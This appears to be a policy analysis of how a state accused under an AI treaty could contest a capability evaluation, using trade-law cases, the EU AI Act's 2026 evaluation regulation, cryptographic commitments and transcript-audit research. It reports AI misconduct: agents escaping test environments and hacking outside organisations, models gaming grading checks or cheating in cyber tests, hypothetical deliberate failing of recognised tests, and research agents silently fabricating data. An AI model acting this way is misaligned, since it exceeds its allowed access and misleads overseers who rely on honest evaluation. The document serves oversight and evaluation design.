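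Under Article 15, the panel sends the governments the factual part of its draft report and then the full draft with its conclusions. Either government may ask the panel to review "precise aspects" of the draft and can request another meeting. The panel must discuss these arguments in its final report. In a chemical weapons challenge inspection, by contrast, the Secretariat can reject the accused state's proposed changes without giving reasons. Interim review is one of the most useful trade-law rules for State A, and it imposes little burden. Under a similar rule, if State A submitted a list of 16 attempts with an objection to each, the inspectorate would have to answer all 16 objections in its final report.

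A panel reviewing a dumping finding checks whether the authority established the facts properly and evaluated them objectively, but it may not reinvestigate the case and substitute its own result. A successful challenge therefore usually sends the matter back to the same authority. After the 2013 ruling, China's ministry recalculated Pilgrim's Pride's margin and raised it from 53.4% to 73.8%. State A might likewise win every procedural argument and still face a second finding from the same inspectorate, perhaps with a higher score.

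### Experts who had to judge their own work

A panel that relies on experts has to choose them carefully. In the 1980s, the European Communities banned beef from cattle treated with certain growth hormones, and in 1998 they lost a WTO case over the ban. The United States and Canada imposed retaliatory duties. In 2003, the Europeans adopted a revised ban based on new risk assessments and argued that they now complied and that the retaliation should end.

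The panel consulted scientists about the new assessments. Two of them, Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis, had taken part in earlier evaluations of the same hormones by JECFA, a joint expert committee of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization. The European assessments disagreed with JECFA's conclusions, so the panel was asking the two scientists to evaluate criticism of work they had helped produce. The Europeans objected, but the panel kept both experts and relied on their evidence.

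In October 2008, the Appellate Body ruled in *US/Canada – Continued Suspension* that these appointments had compromised the panel's independence and impartiality and denied the Europeans due process. It did not have to find that either scientist was dishonest or wrong. A panel could still ask people from JECFA to explain JECFA's work, but it should not have asked them to judge an assessment that challenged that work.

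The Appellate Body reversed the panel's main findings on the science but could not itself decide whether the revised ban was lawful. The dispute was therefore still unsettled nearly four years after the Europeans had started the case, which is a good reason to resolve objections to experts at the start.

The same principle would prevent the people who wrote the 200 tasks or chose the grader from advising on State A's objections, though they could explain what they had done. It should probably apply to software too, since a reviewer that rechecked the 116 successes with the inspectorate's grading model would be using the model to check its own grades. Independent experts may be harder to find than independent software, because few people know how to test models for dangerous abilities, and many of them will have worked for an AI developer or the inspectorate.

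### Secret data in the aircraft disputes

WTO panels have sometimes had to examine information that a company would not want its main competitor to see. In the long disputes between the European Union and the United States over each other's subsidies to Airbus and Boeing, the evidence included sensitive details of pricing and production costs. The panels created a category called "highly sensitive business information". Only approved people could see information in this category, at designated secure places and on computers without a network connection. The public versions of the reports left it out.

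When the Airbus case reached appeal in 2010, the Appellate Body adopted its own protections for sensitive information. It held that objective criteria should determine which information qualified, and that the protections should go no further than the risk of harm required. This is close to the good-cause test, except that an adjudicator applies it instead of the authority that made the accusation.

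An AI treaty could use the same arrangement for the 200 tasks, as a form of confidentiality ring, but with stricter limits on who could read them. The aircraft procedures tried to keep each manufacturer's secrets from its rival, but let the opposing government's approved representatives read them. State A's government may itself want to train the next model on the tasks, so the approved readers would have to be outsiders who could advise State A without telling it what the tasks were.

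### Cases without an appeal, and cases that take years

The Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019. Three members must sit on each case, and the United States had blocked appointments until only one member was left. China was already complaining about the blocked appointments in 2018, when it announced it would lift the chicken duties, according to Inside Trade's *China jabs U.S. for using WTO dispute settlement*. A losing government can still appeal, which stops the case indefinitely because the WTO cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending. The LexisNexis bulletin *WTO DSB compliance ruling and EU appeal* (2025) records that the European Union notified an appeal as late as November 2025.

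Some WTO members have agreed to use arbitration instead, under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Their first appeal concerned Colombia's duties on European frozen chips, and the arbitrators upheld most of the panel's contested rulings, according to LexisNexis' *First WTO MPIA Article 25 appeal award*. The panel in the WTO's *China — Anti-Dumping Measures on Stainless Steel Products from Japan* (2023) also adopted procedures to allow such arbitration. But the arrangement binds only governments that have accepted it. An AI treaty that gave State A a right of appeal would have to prevent any single government from removing that right by refusing to appoint judges.

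Even a working system can be too slow. The chicken dispute lasted from the 2009 investigation until China removed the duties in 2018. The second panel, appointed in July 2016 according to a USTR case summary, alone took 18 months to report. American chicken exports to China fell by almost 90% after the duties took effect, and the WTO agreements provided no compensation for the lost sales.

Trade disputes can last this long partly because the duty normally stays in force throughout, so the exporter bears most of the cost of delay. State A would be in a similar position if the council suspended its model during a review. If the council left the model in use, the other states would bear the risk instead. Either way, State A might well have replaced the model before an 18-month review ended. Only eight months passed between the release of Kimi K2 Thinking and CAISI's test of Kimi K3.

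Disclosure takes much less time. In the steel tubes case, the Chinese ministry sent one European producer its final disclosure on 26 September 2012. The producer's comments are dated 8 October, 12 days later, and the ministry announced its decision a month after that. In the new chicken investigation, Tyson commented on 28 May 2014, also 12 days after disclosure.

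## What can an AI developer demand when European Union evaluators find against it?

In August 2026, the European Union brought in rules on how an AI developer can contest an official evaluation of its model. An accused developer can see the documents that the accusation cites, have outside lawyers and engineers read more of the file, and reply in writing. It has no right to a rerun of the tests or an oral hearing, and it may never see the full record of them. The rules protect only companies, so if the EU found against Kimi K3, its developer, Moonshot, could use them, but China could not.

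The rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, which supplies procedures for the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

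The Act sets no ceiling like the 50% in State A's treaty, so a dispute would probably be over something else, such as a company's risk assessment. Suppose the assessment describes the company's model as poor at hacking, and the Commission's evaluators then count 116 successes in 200 hacking tasks and conclude that the assessment was inadequate.

### Testing that the developer cannot watch

Under Article 2, the Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and the computers that host it, as well as any access that the developer's own employees have. It can also order the developer to disable logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

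In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) supported this power on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. He argued that developers who could monitor the testing might adapt their models to it. BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, replied that without logs a developer cannot check that the evaluators used their access only for the evaluation. It proposed that both sides agree on a logging protocol. CCIA Europe (2026), another industry association, added that the AI Act requires developers to keep powerful models secure, which is hard without logs.

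These objections are mostly about security and trade secrets, but disabling the logs also weakens the developer's defence. Like State A, the developer then has no record of what its model did in the test, and the regulation does not require the Commission to keep one.

The developer also has no special procedure for contesting the terms of access before it must comply. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reports that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, raised this on the day the draft came out. The developer could ask a court to annul the access decision, but refusing access in the meantime would risk a fine.

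### Objecting to the evaluators

The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. Article 3 requires it to consider their ties to AI developers, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months, and each expert must declare any interests. The developer may submit "reasoned observations" about an expert's independence or competence. If these "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert lacks either, the Commission may dismiss the expert but does not have to. In the hormones case, by contrast, the WTO Appellate Body did not need proof that either scientist was biased.

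The Commission can also appoint evaluators directly from the AI Act's Scientific Panel, which has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. CCIA Europe objected that the panel also alerts the AI Office to dangerous models. A panel member could therefore help issue an alert about a model and then test whether the alert was justified. The final text allows this, although the developer could object.

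Article 3 covers people and organisations but does not mention software. If the experts used a grader built on a competitor's model, the developer would have no clear right to object until it received the preliminary findings, and then only if it knew which grader they had used.

### Taking a model off the market first

Article 5 lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a formal case. The Commission can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and a *prima facie* finding of a breach, meaning one that looks justified at first sight. The article does not mention hearing the developer first.

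CCIA Europe wanted the power removed, arguing that EU law allows such measures only against AI systems, the products built on models. That argument is overstated, because Article 93 of the AI Act already lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The association's complaint about the missing hearing is stronger, although a developer could still rely on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which entitles everyone to be heard before an authority takes an individual measure against them.

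Uuk had the opposite worry. He thought it arbitrary that the Commission could order interim measures only before opening a case, since an investigation might take a long time and uncover a serious risk. The Commission changed neither point.

### Twenty-one days and a confidentiality ring

If the Commission thinks it can prove a breach, it sends the developer preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The reply may not exceed 50 pages, not counting annexes that contain only evidence, so a developer that disputed all 116 successes would have less than half a page for each.

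The developer cannot see the file until it receives the preliminary findings, so it must read the evidence and respond to it in the same few weeks. The regulation does not pause the deadline while the two sides arrange access. The developer can ask for an extension, but must do so before the deadline and give reasons.

Article 8 gives the company every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, with business secrets and other confidential information redacted. It also lets a confidentiality ring of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts read the documents on the file without redactions, subject to some exceptions.

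The company chooses the ring's members, none of whom may be its employees, and gives their names to the Commission, which sets the terms of disclosure. Members read the documents electronically or at the Commission's premises and may not reveal the contents to anyone who has not signed the terms, including their own client. If they join the company or a competitor at any time up to three years after the investigation ends, they must report it and confirm that they no longer have the documents.

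In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from the confidentiality ring if the likely harm to whoever supplied it outweighs its importance to the defence.

A ring would let the developer's outside advisers check the 116 successes, but not its own engineers, who know the model best. If an outside expert noticed that the model called a tool in an odd format on attempt 73, the engineers might see at once that the harness was set up wrongly, but the expert could not show them the record. Within a week of getting access, the expert can ask for a version that the company may see or for another outside adviser to join the ring. The Commission may agree only in exceptional cases, when the request is essential to the defence.

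A week is little time to read long agent transcripts. An AI model could help, but sending the transcripts to a commercial model would probably disclose them to the company that runs it, which might be the accused developer.

A treaty could give State A a similar ring, but the rules on changing jobs would offer little protection because a government can pressure its own citizens without employing them. State A's advisers might therefore have to come from other countries, and State A would have to trust them too.

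### Are the test records "internal documents"?

The right of access does not cover "internal documents" of the Commission or the Scientific Panel, and the regulation does not define the term. Whether the developer can find 16 wrongly counted successes may depend on what the term includes.

Emails about which tasks to choose and drafts of the evaluation report would almost certainly be internal. The logs of the 200 attempts are different, because they record what happened rather than what officials thought. The Commission's 2005 notice on access to the file in competition cases supports this distinction. It treats internal documents as having no value as evidence, so companies do not need them. Under the notice, companies can also see the results of any study commissioned for the case, along with its terms of reference and methodology. By analogy, the logs would count as results, and the test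 design and the grader's instructions as methodology. But the notice does not apply to the AI Act, so the Commission could take a narrower view.

The EU's Court of Justice has also ruled on a company's access to an economic model used against it. In 2013, the Commission blocked the delivery company UPS from buying its rival TNT, relying partly on a statistical model of how the merger would affect prices. It had discussed earlier versions with UPS but never showed UPS the final one. In *Commission v United Parcel Service* (2019), the Court upheld the annulment of the Commission's decision. UPS only had to show that it might have defended itself better, not that the outcome would have been different. A developer could make a similar argument if the Commission withheld the final scoring rule or the grader's instructions.

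Even if these records are not internal, the developer might not get them. It is entitled only to documents that the preliminary findings mention, so if the findings cite only a report, it might get the report but not the logs behind it. The confidentiality ring can see documents "on the file", but an outside expert might keep the logs on a laboratory server and never add them to the file.

The developer could end up with better access to evaluation tasks that belong to an outside testing company than to tasks the Commission wrote. The company's tasks are its business secrets, which members of the confidentiality ring can normally read. The Commission's tasks may be its own confidential information, which Article 8 excludes from the right of access altogether.

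The Commission may still disclose and use whatever it needs to prove a breach. But the regulation does not expressly require it to search its internal records for material that would help the developer, such as a check showing that the grader passed 16% of wrong answers.

### No right to a rerun or a hearing

The regulation does not entitle the developer to a rerun. The developer can test the model itself and submit the results, but it cannot repeat the Commission's test if the tasks are withheld from it. Experts in the confidentiality ring might be able to repeat the test, since they are allowed to use the documents for the defence. That would be impractical if they could read the tasks only in a room at the Commission.

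The developer has no right to an oral hearing either. BSA asked for one, along with an independent hearing officer to settle procedural disputes, and pointed out that EU competition cases have both. It argued that written replies alone might not be enough for disputes about how a model works or how dangerous it is. The regulation's preamble justifies written replies as a balance between efficiency and the right to be heard. A written reply may well be better than a speech for going through a list of disputed attempts, but a hearing would be more useful for questioning the evaluators about choices they had not written down.

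### What changed after the consultation

The Commission published its draft in March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. The final text improved the developer's position in several ways but left the Commission's main powers intact.

| Issue | March draft | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Not expressly tied to the purpose of the evaluation | Must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
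| Logs | The developer may have to "disable and remove" them | The developer may have to disable them |
| Experts' interests | No declaration required | Declaration required |
| Objections to experts | No formal right | Reasoned observations |
| Time to reply | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | By decision, with examples of grounds but no complete list |
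| Oral hearing | None | None |

Dropping "and remove" could matter, because a developer can switch a disabled log back on after the test. CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks to reply, and up to two months in complex cases, so 21 days is halfway between the draft's 14-day minimum and the four-week minimum CCIA Europe wanted. BSA tried to have access to weights removed from the text, but failed.

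The Future of Life Institute got the declarations of interest it wanted, but its proposal that the Commission publish a summary of each evaluation was not adopted. Publishing summaries would let outsiders look for mistakes, but it could also damage a developer's reputation before a court had reviewed the finding.

### Going to court

The regulation mentions the EU courts only briefly, because their powers come from the EU treaties and the AI Act. A developer has about two months to ask the General Court to annul a decision, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. If the decision imposes a fine, the court can cancel, reduce or increase it. The developer can normally challenge only a final decision, because preliminary findings do not change its legal position. The decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

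The judges can check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it supports the Commission's conclusion, but they do not rerun the evaluation. Their review could help a developer that had found the 16 errors more than one that had never seen the logs, although the second developer could complain about the lack of access. The process is slow. UPS won its final judgment six years after the Commission blocked its merger with TNT, and by then FedEx had bought TNT.

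EU law has also dealt with an accused state. In 2021, the Court of Justice held that Venezuela was a "legal person" that could challenge EU sanctions, whereas the American court in *Price v. Libya* had refused to treat a foreign state as a person. But in 2023, the General Court rejected Venezuela's argument that the EU should have heard it before imposing the sanctions, because they were general measures of foreign policy. State A might likewise be allowed to sue but have no right to a hearing beforehand.

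### Anthropic and OpenAI

The Commission may soon open its first formal cases under these rules. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission began talks with both companies in July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

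*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

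Neither company appears to have made a procedural objection in public. The main objection so far comes from outside lawyers, who question whether the AI Act applies at all, since it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption is a serious argument, but it doesn't address whether anyone measured the models correctly.

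Neither company has a right to see the Commission's file on it yet, because the Commission has not announced preliminary findings. If formal cases open, much of the evidence will probably come from the companies' own logs, so the cases may not settle whether a developer can see the Commission's logs. They could if the AI Office tests the models itself, which the AI Act allows when a developer's information is insufficient.

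## Should the accused state see the test designs?

State A should see the definition of the banned ability, the scoring rules, the pass mark and the harness settings in full, because hiding them protects very little. Whether it should see the 200 tasks is harder to decide, because State A may need them to show that the test was flawed, while the inspectorate may need to keep them secret so that it can use them to test the next model.

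### What a state cannot argue without the design

An inspectorate can test the right model on secure computers and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose that in 30 of the 200 tasks, the instructions accidentally included the password that the model was supposed to steal. The model could pass those tasks without any hacking ability, and nobody could tell that from a score of 58%. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat secure testing as a fairly narrow technical problem. They expect it to take much longer to develop tests that measure what they should.

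State A may also suspect that the inspectorate changed the rules after seeing the result. Suppose the model had three attempts at each task, and the original design counted a task as solved only if at least two succeeded. If the inspectorate later decided that one was enough, the score might rise from 45% to 58% with no change in the model. State A would need to see the original rule to prove that it had been changed.

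Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often leave details of their test designs out of published reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a reporting standard with 28 criteria for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A report that fully meets the standard states which scores would show that a model has a dangerous ability, and whether the evaluators chose those scores before or after the test. It also gives the number of tasks, the scoring method, the grader, the model version and at least one example task, with dangerous parts redacted if necessary.

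The standard is voluntary and covers only the quality of the reporting, so a report on a bad test can meet it. State A can still use it as a guide to what evaluators can safely publish. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and changed or dropped criteria that they thought might expose sensitive information. An inspectorate would struggle to justify giving an accused state less information than the standard would give the general public.

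### Why an inspectorate would keep tasks secret

Models sometimes memorise published tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which have completed the main stage of training but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a new question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, went on to write out other questions and answers from the same tests. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a spelling mistake in one of them. It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

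When the researchers gave no credit for reproduced questions, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and ERNIE dropped from first to last among the four models. This probably overcorrects, because the model might have solved some of those questions without having seen them.

Grading rules can leak too. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but does not mention the vocal ranges that a hidden test checks. When the researchers asked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges. An AI judge found signs of similar knowledge in the model's normal work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3.

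These leaks raise scores, but State A wants a low score, so the greater danger to the inspectorate is a model that recognises a leaked test and deliberately fails it. Changing the tasks each time would reduce that danger. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of a set of programming tasks in their original form and 68.0% after changes to their requirements or starting code.

Leaked tasks could also harm an innocent state. Suppose State A's copy reaches the internet and developers in another country unknowingly train on it. Their model may then score above its real ability and appear to break a limit it would otherwise have met. Kimi's two results, for example, would fall on opposite sides of a 75% ceiling. Compliant states therefore also have reason to keep the tasks secret.

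Some test tasks contain dangerous information. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes private tests of workflows that lead directly to harmful biological agents, or to stand-ins for them. A hacking task built around an unrepaired flaw in real software would also be risky because it would show attackers where the flaw is. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving such details to an independent third party, which would provide a statement for the public report. In State A's case, that third party should also be free to say that a task is bad.

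The inspectorate also needs the same tasks to test other states, so it may have to replace any it discloses, and good replacements can be slow to write. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable research questions a year. Automation may speed this up. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) found that three leading models showed much weaker signs of memorisation on automatically generated problems than on existing benchmarks. But replacement tasks would also have to be about as difficult as the old ones. Otherwise two states could face different rules, because a 50% limit on easy tasks is stricter than a 50% limit on hard ones.

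The case for secrecy also depends on how the inspectorate ran the test. If the model ran on State A's own computers, State A may have recorded every task as it arrived. Scher and Thiergart suggest running evaluations in a sealed part of the chip, so that neither side can read the other's secrets, but they doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. An inspectorate that tested State A's model without such protection could not convincingly cite secrecy as a reason to withhold the tasks from State A.

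### Dividing the design into parts

The treaty or a public annex should define the banned ability. A state cannot comply with a limit it has not read, and knowing that the test involves breaking into simulated networks does not help a model pass or fail it.

State A should receive **the scoring rules** before the test, including those for refusals, partial successes and suspected cheating. A state could try to exploit them, for instance by training its model to stop one step before completing an attack, but an inspector who read the record would probably notice. The inspectorate should protect answer keys and the checks for individual tasks as it protects the tasks themselves, because they give the tasks away.

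State A's treaty already sets the pass mark at 50%, but State A also needs to know in advance how large a margin of error the inspectorate will allow, and whether a result of 51% counts as a breach. A state could use this information to aim for 49%, but a model that really scores 49% complies with the treaty.

**The harness settings** can stay confidential until the preliminary finding. If State A knew the exact instructions and tool names beforehand, it could train its model to recognise the test. After the finding, State A needs the settings to compare the test with its own declaration. It could also run the same harness on its own tasks to see whether the score was plausible. The inspectorate can change the wording before it tests another model.

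**Sample tasks** are useful both before and after the test. A few unscored practice tasks would let State A object early to a misunderstanding about the banned ability. After an accusation, it should see some of the tasks that did count. Suppose broken tasks produced 16 of the 116 successes. A random sample of 20 from the 116 would have a 96% chance of including at least one broken task, but would include fewer than three on average. The sample could therefore reveal a problem without identifying enough errors to clear State A. If the sample includes a broken task, State A's experts should be allowed to examine the rest of the 116.

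The full task set should normally go to outside experts in a confidentiality ring, like the one in the European Union's rules, and not to State A's government. The good-cause test from trade law could apply to any task the inspectorate wanted to withhold from those experts too.

### How a cryptographic commitment works

The inspectorate could commit to its test design in these steps:

1. The inspectorate puts the tasks, scoring rules, pass mark, grader's instructions and harness into one file, and adds a long random string called a salt.
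2. It runs the file through a hash function, a formula that turns a file of any length into a short code. One common function, SHA-256, produces a code of 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different code.
3. It sends the code to State A and the other treaty members before the test begins.
4. If State A disputes the result, the inspectorate gives the file and the salt to a neutral expert.
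5. The expert runs the file through the same function. If the result matches the code that State A received, this is the original file.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines a commitment by two properties. It is hiding, meaning the code reveals nothing about the contents, and binding, meaning nobody can feasibly produce a second file that fits the same code. Without the salt, someone could learn a short secret, such as a margin of error, by hashing every plausible value until one matched.

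A match proves that the design has not changed since State A received the code. It does not prove that the test was sound, since a file with 30 accidentally revealed passwords would still match. It also does not prove that the inspectorate followed the design, because inspectors might have committed to one grader and used another.

The inspectorate could even prepare several designs, publish a code for each and later reveal only the one that produced the highest score. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) addresses a closely related trick. Its protocol, NoCherry, is meant to let people who hold private data, such as secret AI tests, prove that a sample from it is random. The holder hashes each item separately and registers the codes with several independent servers. Seconds later, a public random number appears that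 neither the holder nor the auditors control, and it determines which items the holder must reveal.

A dishonest holder could make several draws in secret and publish the most flattering one. Karamuk and colleagues consider a sample of 100 drawn from 1,000 items, ten of which are bad. They calculate that the holder has a 35% chance of avoiding every bad item in one draw, but an 88% chance of doing so at least once in five draws. They propose registering only one commitment under a name agreed in advance. An AI treaty could likewise allow only one numbered commitment per evaluation. After a dispute, the inspectorate could use a NoCherry draw to choose which 20 of the 116 tasks State A sees. The protocol cannot show that the list of tasks is complete, so State A's experts would have to compare the list with the score report.

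If the codes do not match, the reason may not be obvious. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes that rival states commit in a similar way to records of what their AI chips have done. A mismatch in that system might come from cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on how to investigate one. In State A's case, someone may only have corrected a spelling mistake in a task. Hashing each task separately would confine the mismatch to that task, and the treaty could exclude the task from the score unless the inspectorate produced the original.

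### Releasing the tasks after a dispute

The inspectorate could also stop using the disputed tasks and release them. The mathematicians Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues tried a version of this in their First Proof project. In February 2026, they published ten research questions and posted encrypted answers, to be opened about a week later. They accepted that publication made the questions useless for future tests, but it also let anyone examine them.

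The second version is closer to what an inspectorate would need. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) kept ten new problems secret until they had tested four AI systems. They then released the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports and the logs, and planned a third batch for later in the year. Preparing, testing and grading even ten problems took about three months and 30 expert referees.

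If the inspectorate released all 200 tasks in this way, outside researchers might find mistakes that both it and State A had missed. But a guilty state could dispute every finding just to use up the task bank. To prevent this, the inspectorate could retire only the tasks that State A challenges, and charge State A for replacements if its objections prove frivolous. The inspectorate would also have to finish testing other states on the same tasks before releasing them, which might delay State A's defence, and it could never publish the most dangerous tasks.

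Retired tasks can also weaken the tasks that remain secret. A developer could write hundreds of problems like the retired ones and train on them, which *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* distinguishes from training on the test itself. The inspectorate would therefore need a bank of varied tasks, not thousands of small variations on the same few.

### Reading secrets in a supervised room

When release is too risky, the inspectorate may offer to let State A's experts read the tasks in a secure room. A New Jersey appeals court considered a similar offer in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Prosecutors had charged Pickett with murder after a shooting in Jersey City. They relied partly on TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely a person is to have contributed to a mixed DNA sample. It linked Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask. Pickett's lawyers wanted the source code, which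 TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, regarded as a trade secret.

Cybergenetics offered to let a defence expert look at the code under supervision, on a computer the company provided. The expert could take notes only by hand and would automatically owe $1,000,000 for a breach of confidentiality. The program had about 170,000 lines, and the company's co-founder estimated that reading them all would take eight and a half years. Pickett's expert also wanted to run the code, because some errors appear only when a program runs.

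The court rejected these terms because they prevented meaningful review. It ordered the state to provide the code and records of testing, bugs and changes under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and how they may use it. A defendant must first show a "particularized need". The factors the court listed are whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how the court can protect the secret, and anything else particular to the case.

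The Appellate Division relied on the history of similar programs. New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool had passed validation studies, but a review of its code found an undisclosed step that tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The court's other main example, STRmix, is weaker support for opening the code because, as the court acknowledged, testing had first revealed its errors. Eighteen other courts had refused access to TrueAllele's code, but the New Jersey judges were not persuaded, because none of those courts had examined whether the code correctly carried out the program's scientific method.

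*Pickett* cannot give State A a legal right. It concerned a criminal defendant whose liberty was at stake and who had constitutional rights that a foreign state lacks. A U.S. state appeals court decided the case, which dealt with a hearing on whether the DNA evidence was reliable enough to use.

The court's reasoning helps State A most with the harness and the grader, because they are also software that may not work as intended. The court noted that a breathalyser reading can be checked against a blood sample, whereas TrueAllele's estimate has no independently known true value to check it against. A model's hacking ability has no such value either, so it is more important to examine how the inspectorate produced the score.

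This reasoning applies less well to the test tasks, which may stop working once the accused state has studied them. A DNA program or a method for detecting sarin still works after the other side has studied it. Pickett's proposed order also excluded anyone with a commercial or employment interest in competing software. A comparable rule would exclude nearly everyone who builds models for State A.

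Outside experts could still use a secure room if they were allowed to search the tasks, run the harness and grader on an isolated computer, and consult one another. They should also be able to type notes and copy short extracts for a confidential report. Someone outside the testing team should check what leaves the room.

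## Which raw outputs and records should it receive?

State A's outside experts should receive every record from the evaluation, including those from runs that did not count towards the score. State A's government should receive the same records with secret material removed. Most tests of AI agents report only whether each attempt passed or failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that these results alone cannot show whether a score reflects what the model can do.

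### The records a test leaves

The main record is the transcript of each attempt. It contains the model's instructions, its reasoning, the commands it sends to other programs (tool calls), and the results those programs return. The inspectorate's test would also leave several other records.

| Record | What State A can check with it |
|---|---|
| Full transcripts, with tool calls and their results | Whether the model solved the task or found the answer some other way |
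| Logs from the target machines and the network | Whether the tool calls in the transcript really happened |
| The grader's instructions, what it read and each verdict | Which of the 116 successes are doubtful |
| Exact versions of the model, harness and grader | Whether the inspectorate tested the declared model with approved software |
| Random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices) | Whether the 200 tasks were a random draw from the bank |
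| A register of all runs, including failed and discarded ones | Whether someone picked the result |
| Messages between the testing agents | Whether one agent's mistake spread to the others |
| Human changes to scores or to the report | Whether the test itself produced the 58% |

State A needs a list of every human change to a score, an exclusion or a conclusion, with the reason and the name of the person who made it. The inspectorate could fairly object to handing over human edits, because inspectors need to discuss a draft frankly, but State A does not need a record of that discussion.

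### Results that changed when people read the transcripts

Kirgis and colleagues studied the results of 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent must follow an airline's policy while dealing with a simulated customer. The score was the share of tasks that a model could be expected to complete five times out of five.

The researchers first looked for tasks that almost every model failed, or that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. AI judges that were not shown the original results then read the transcripts alongside the official answers, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. The official answer contradicted the policy in nine tasks, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the other eight had database or grading errors. With these tasks excluded, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

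A correction like that would push State A further over its limit, so asking for transcripts is a risk for an accused state.

Transcripts have also exposed inflated scores. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes an agent whose harness contained examples copied from the test it was taking. The researchers discovered this only after running the agent, and they excluded the agent from their analysis. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) compares scores with and without a known loophole in five cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, the loophole added between 0.447 and 1.00, and in the worst case an empty submission earned full marks. These cases are not typical, because the researchers chose tests with proven loopholes. They could also measure the effect only where the surviving records supported a fair comparison score.

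The US evaluator CAISI found much less cheating when it searched its own old transcripts. According to NIST, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of 498 programming tasks with code that satisfied the checks without properly fixing the problem. GPT-5 found the answer online three times in a test of 40 hacking tasks.

But on another hacking test, several models exploited the same loopholes in the same few tasks. GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server with a specially crafted request, and instead flooded it with random data until it stopped responding.

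Attempts to cheat are more common than successful cheating. The Decoder reports that models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs in UK AISI's cyber evaluations. UK AISI treats such figures as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. On this evidence, cheating alone would rarely explain 16 false successes in 200 attempts, but a leak or a loophole that affected many tasks could explain them.

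An inspectorate that accuses a state should have to give it at least the transcripts of the AI runs behind the finding. Some public rankings of AI agents already require transcripts. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on computer tasks, began requiring one for every passing run after its community found several cases of cheating.

### Why a summary cannot replace the transcripts

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two systems that use AI agents to carry out a research project and write a paper about it. The agents sometimes used only part of the data they had received, or made up new data, without saying so in the paper.

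The researchers then collected 200 projects for each of four kinds of fault, half with the fault and half without, and asked an AI auditor to tell them apart. The auditor was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Even with the logs and code, it wrongly flagged 30% of the projects without the fault. The researchers had planted some of the faults themselves, and both systems ran on models that are now old. Newer agents may write more honest reports, but even a very good auditor cannot detect a fault from a report that omits it.

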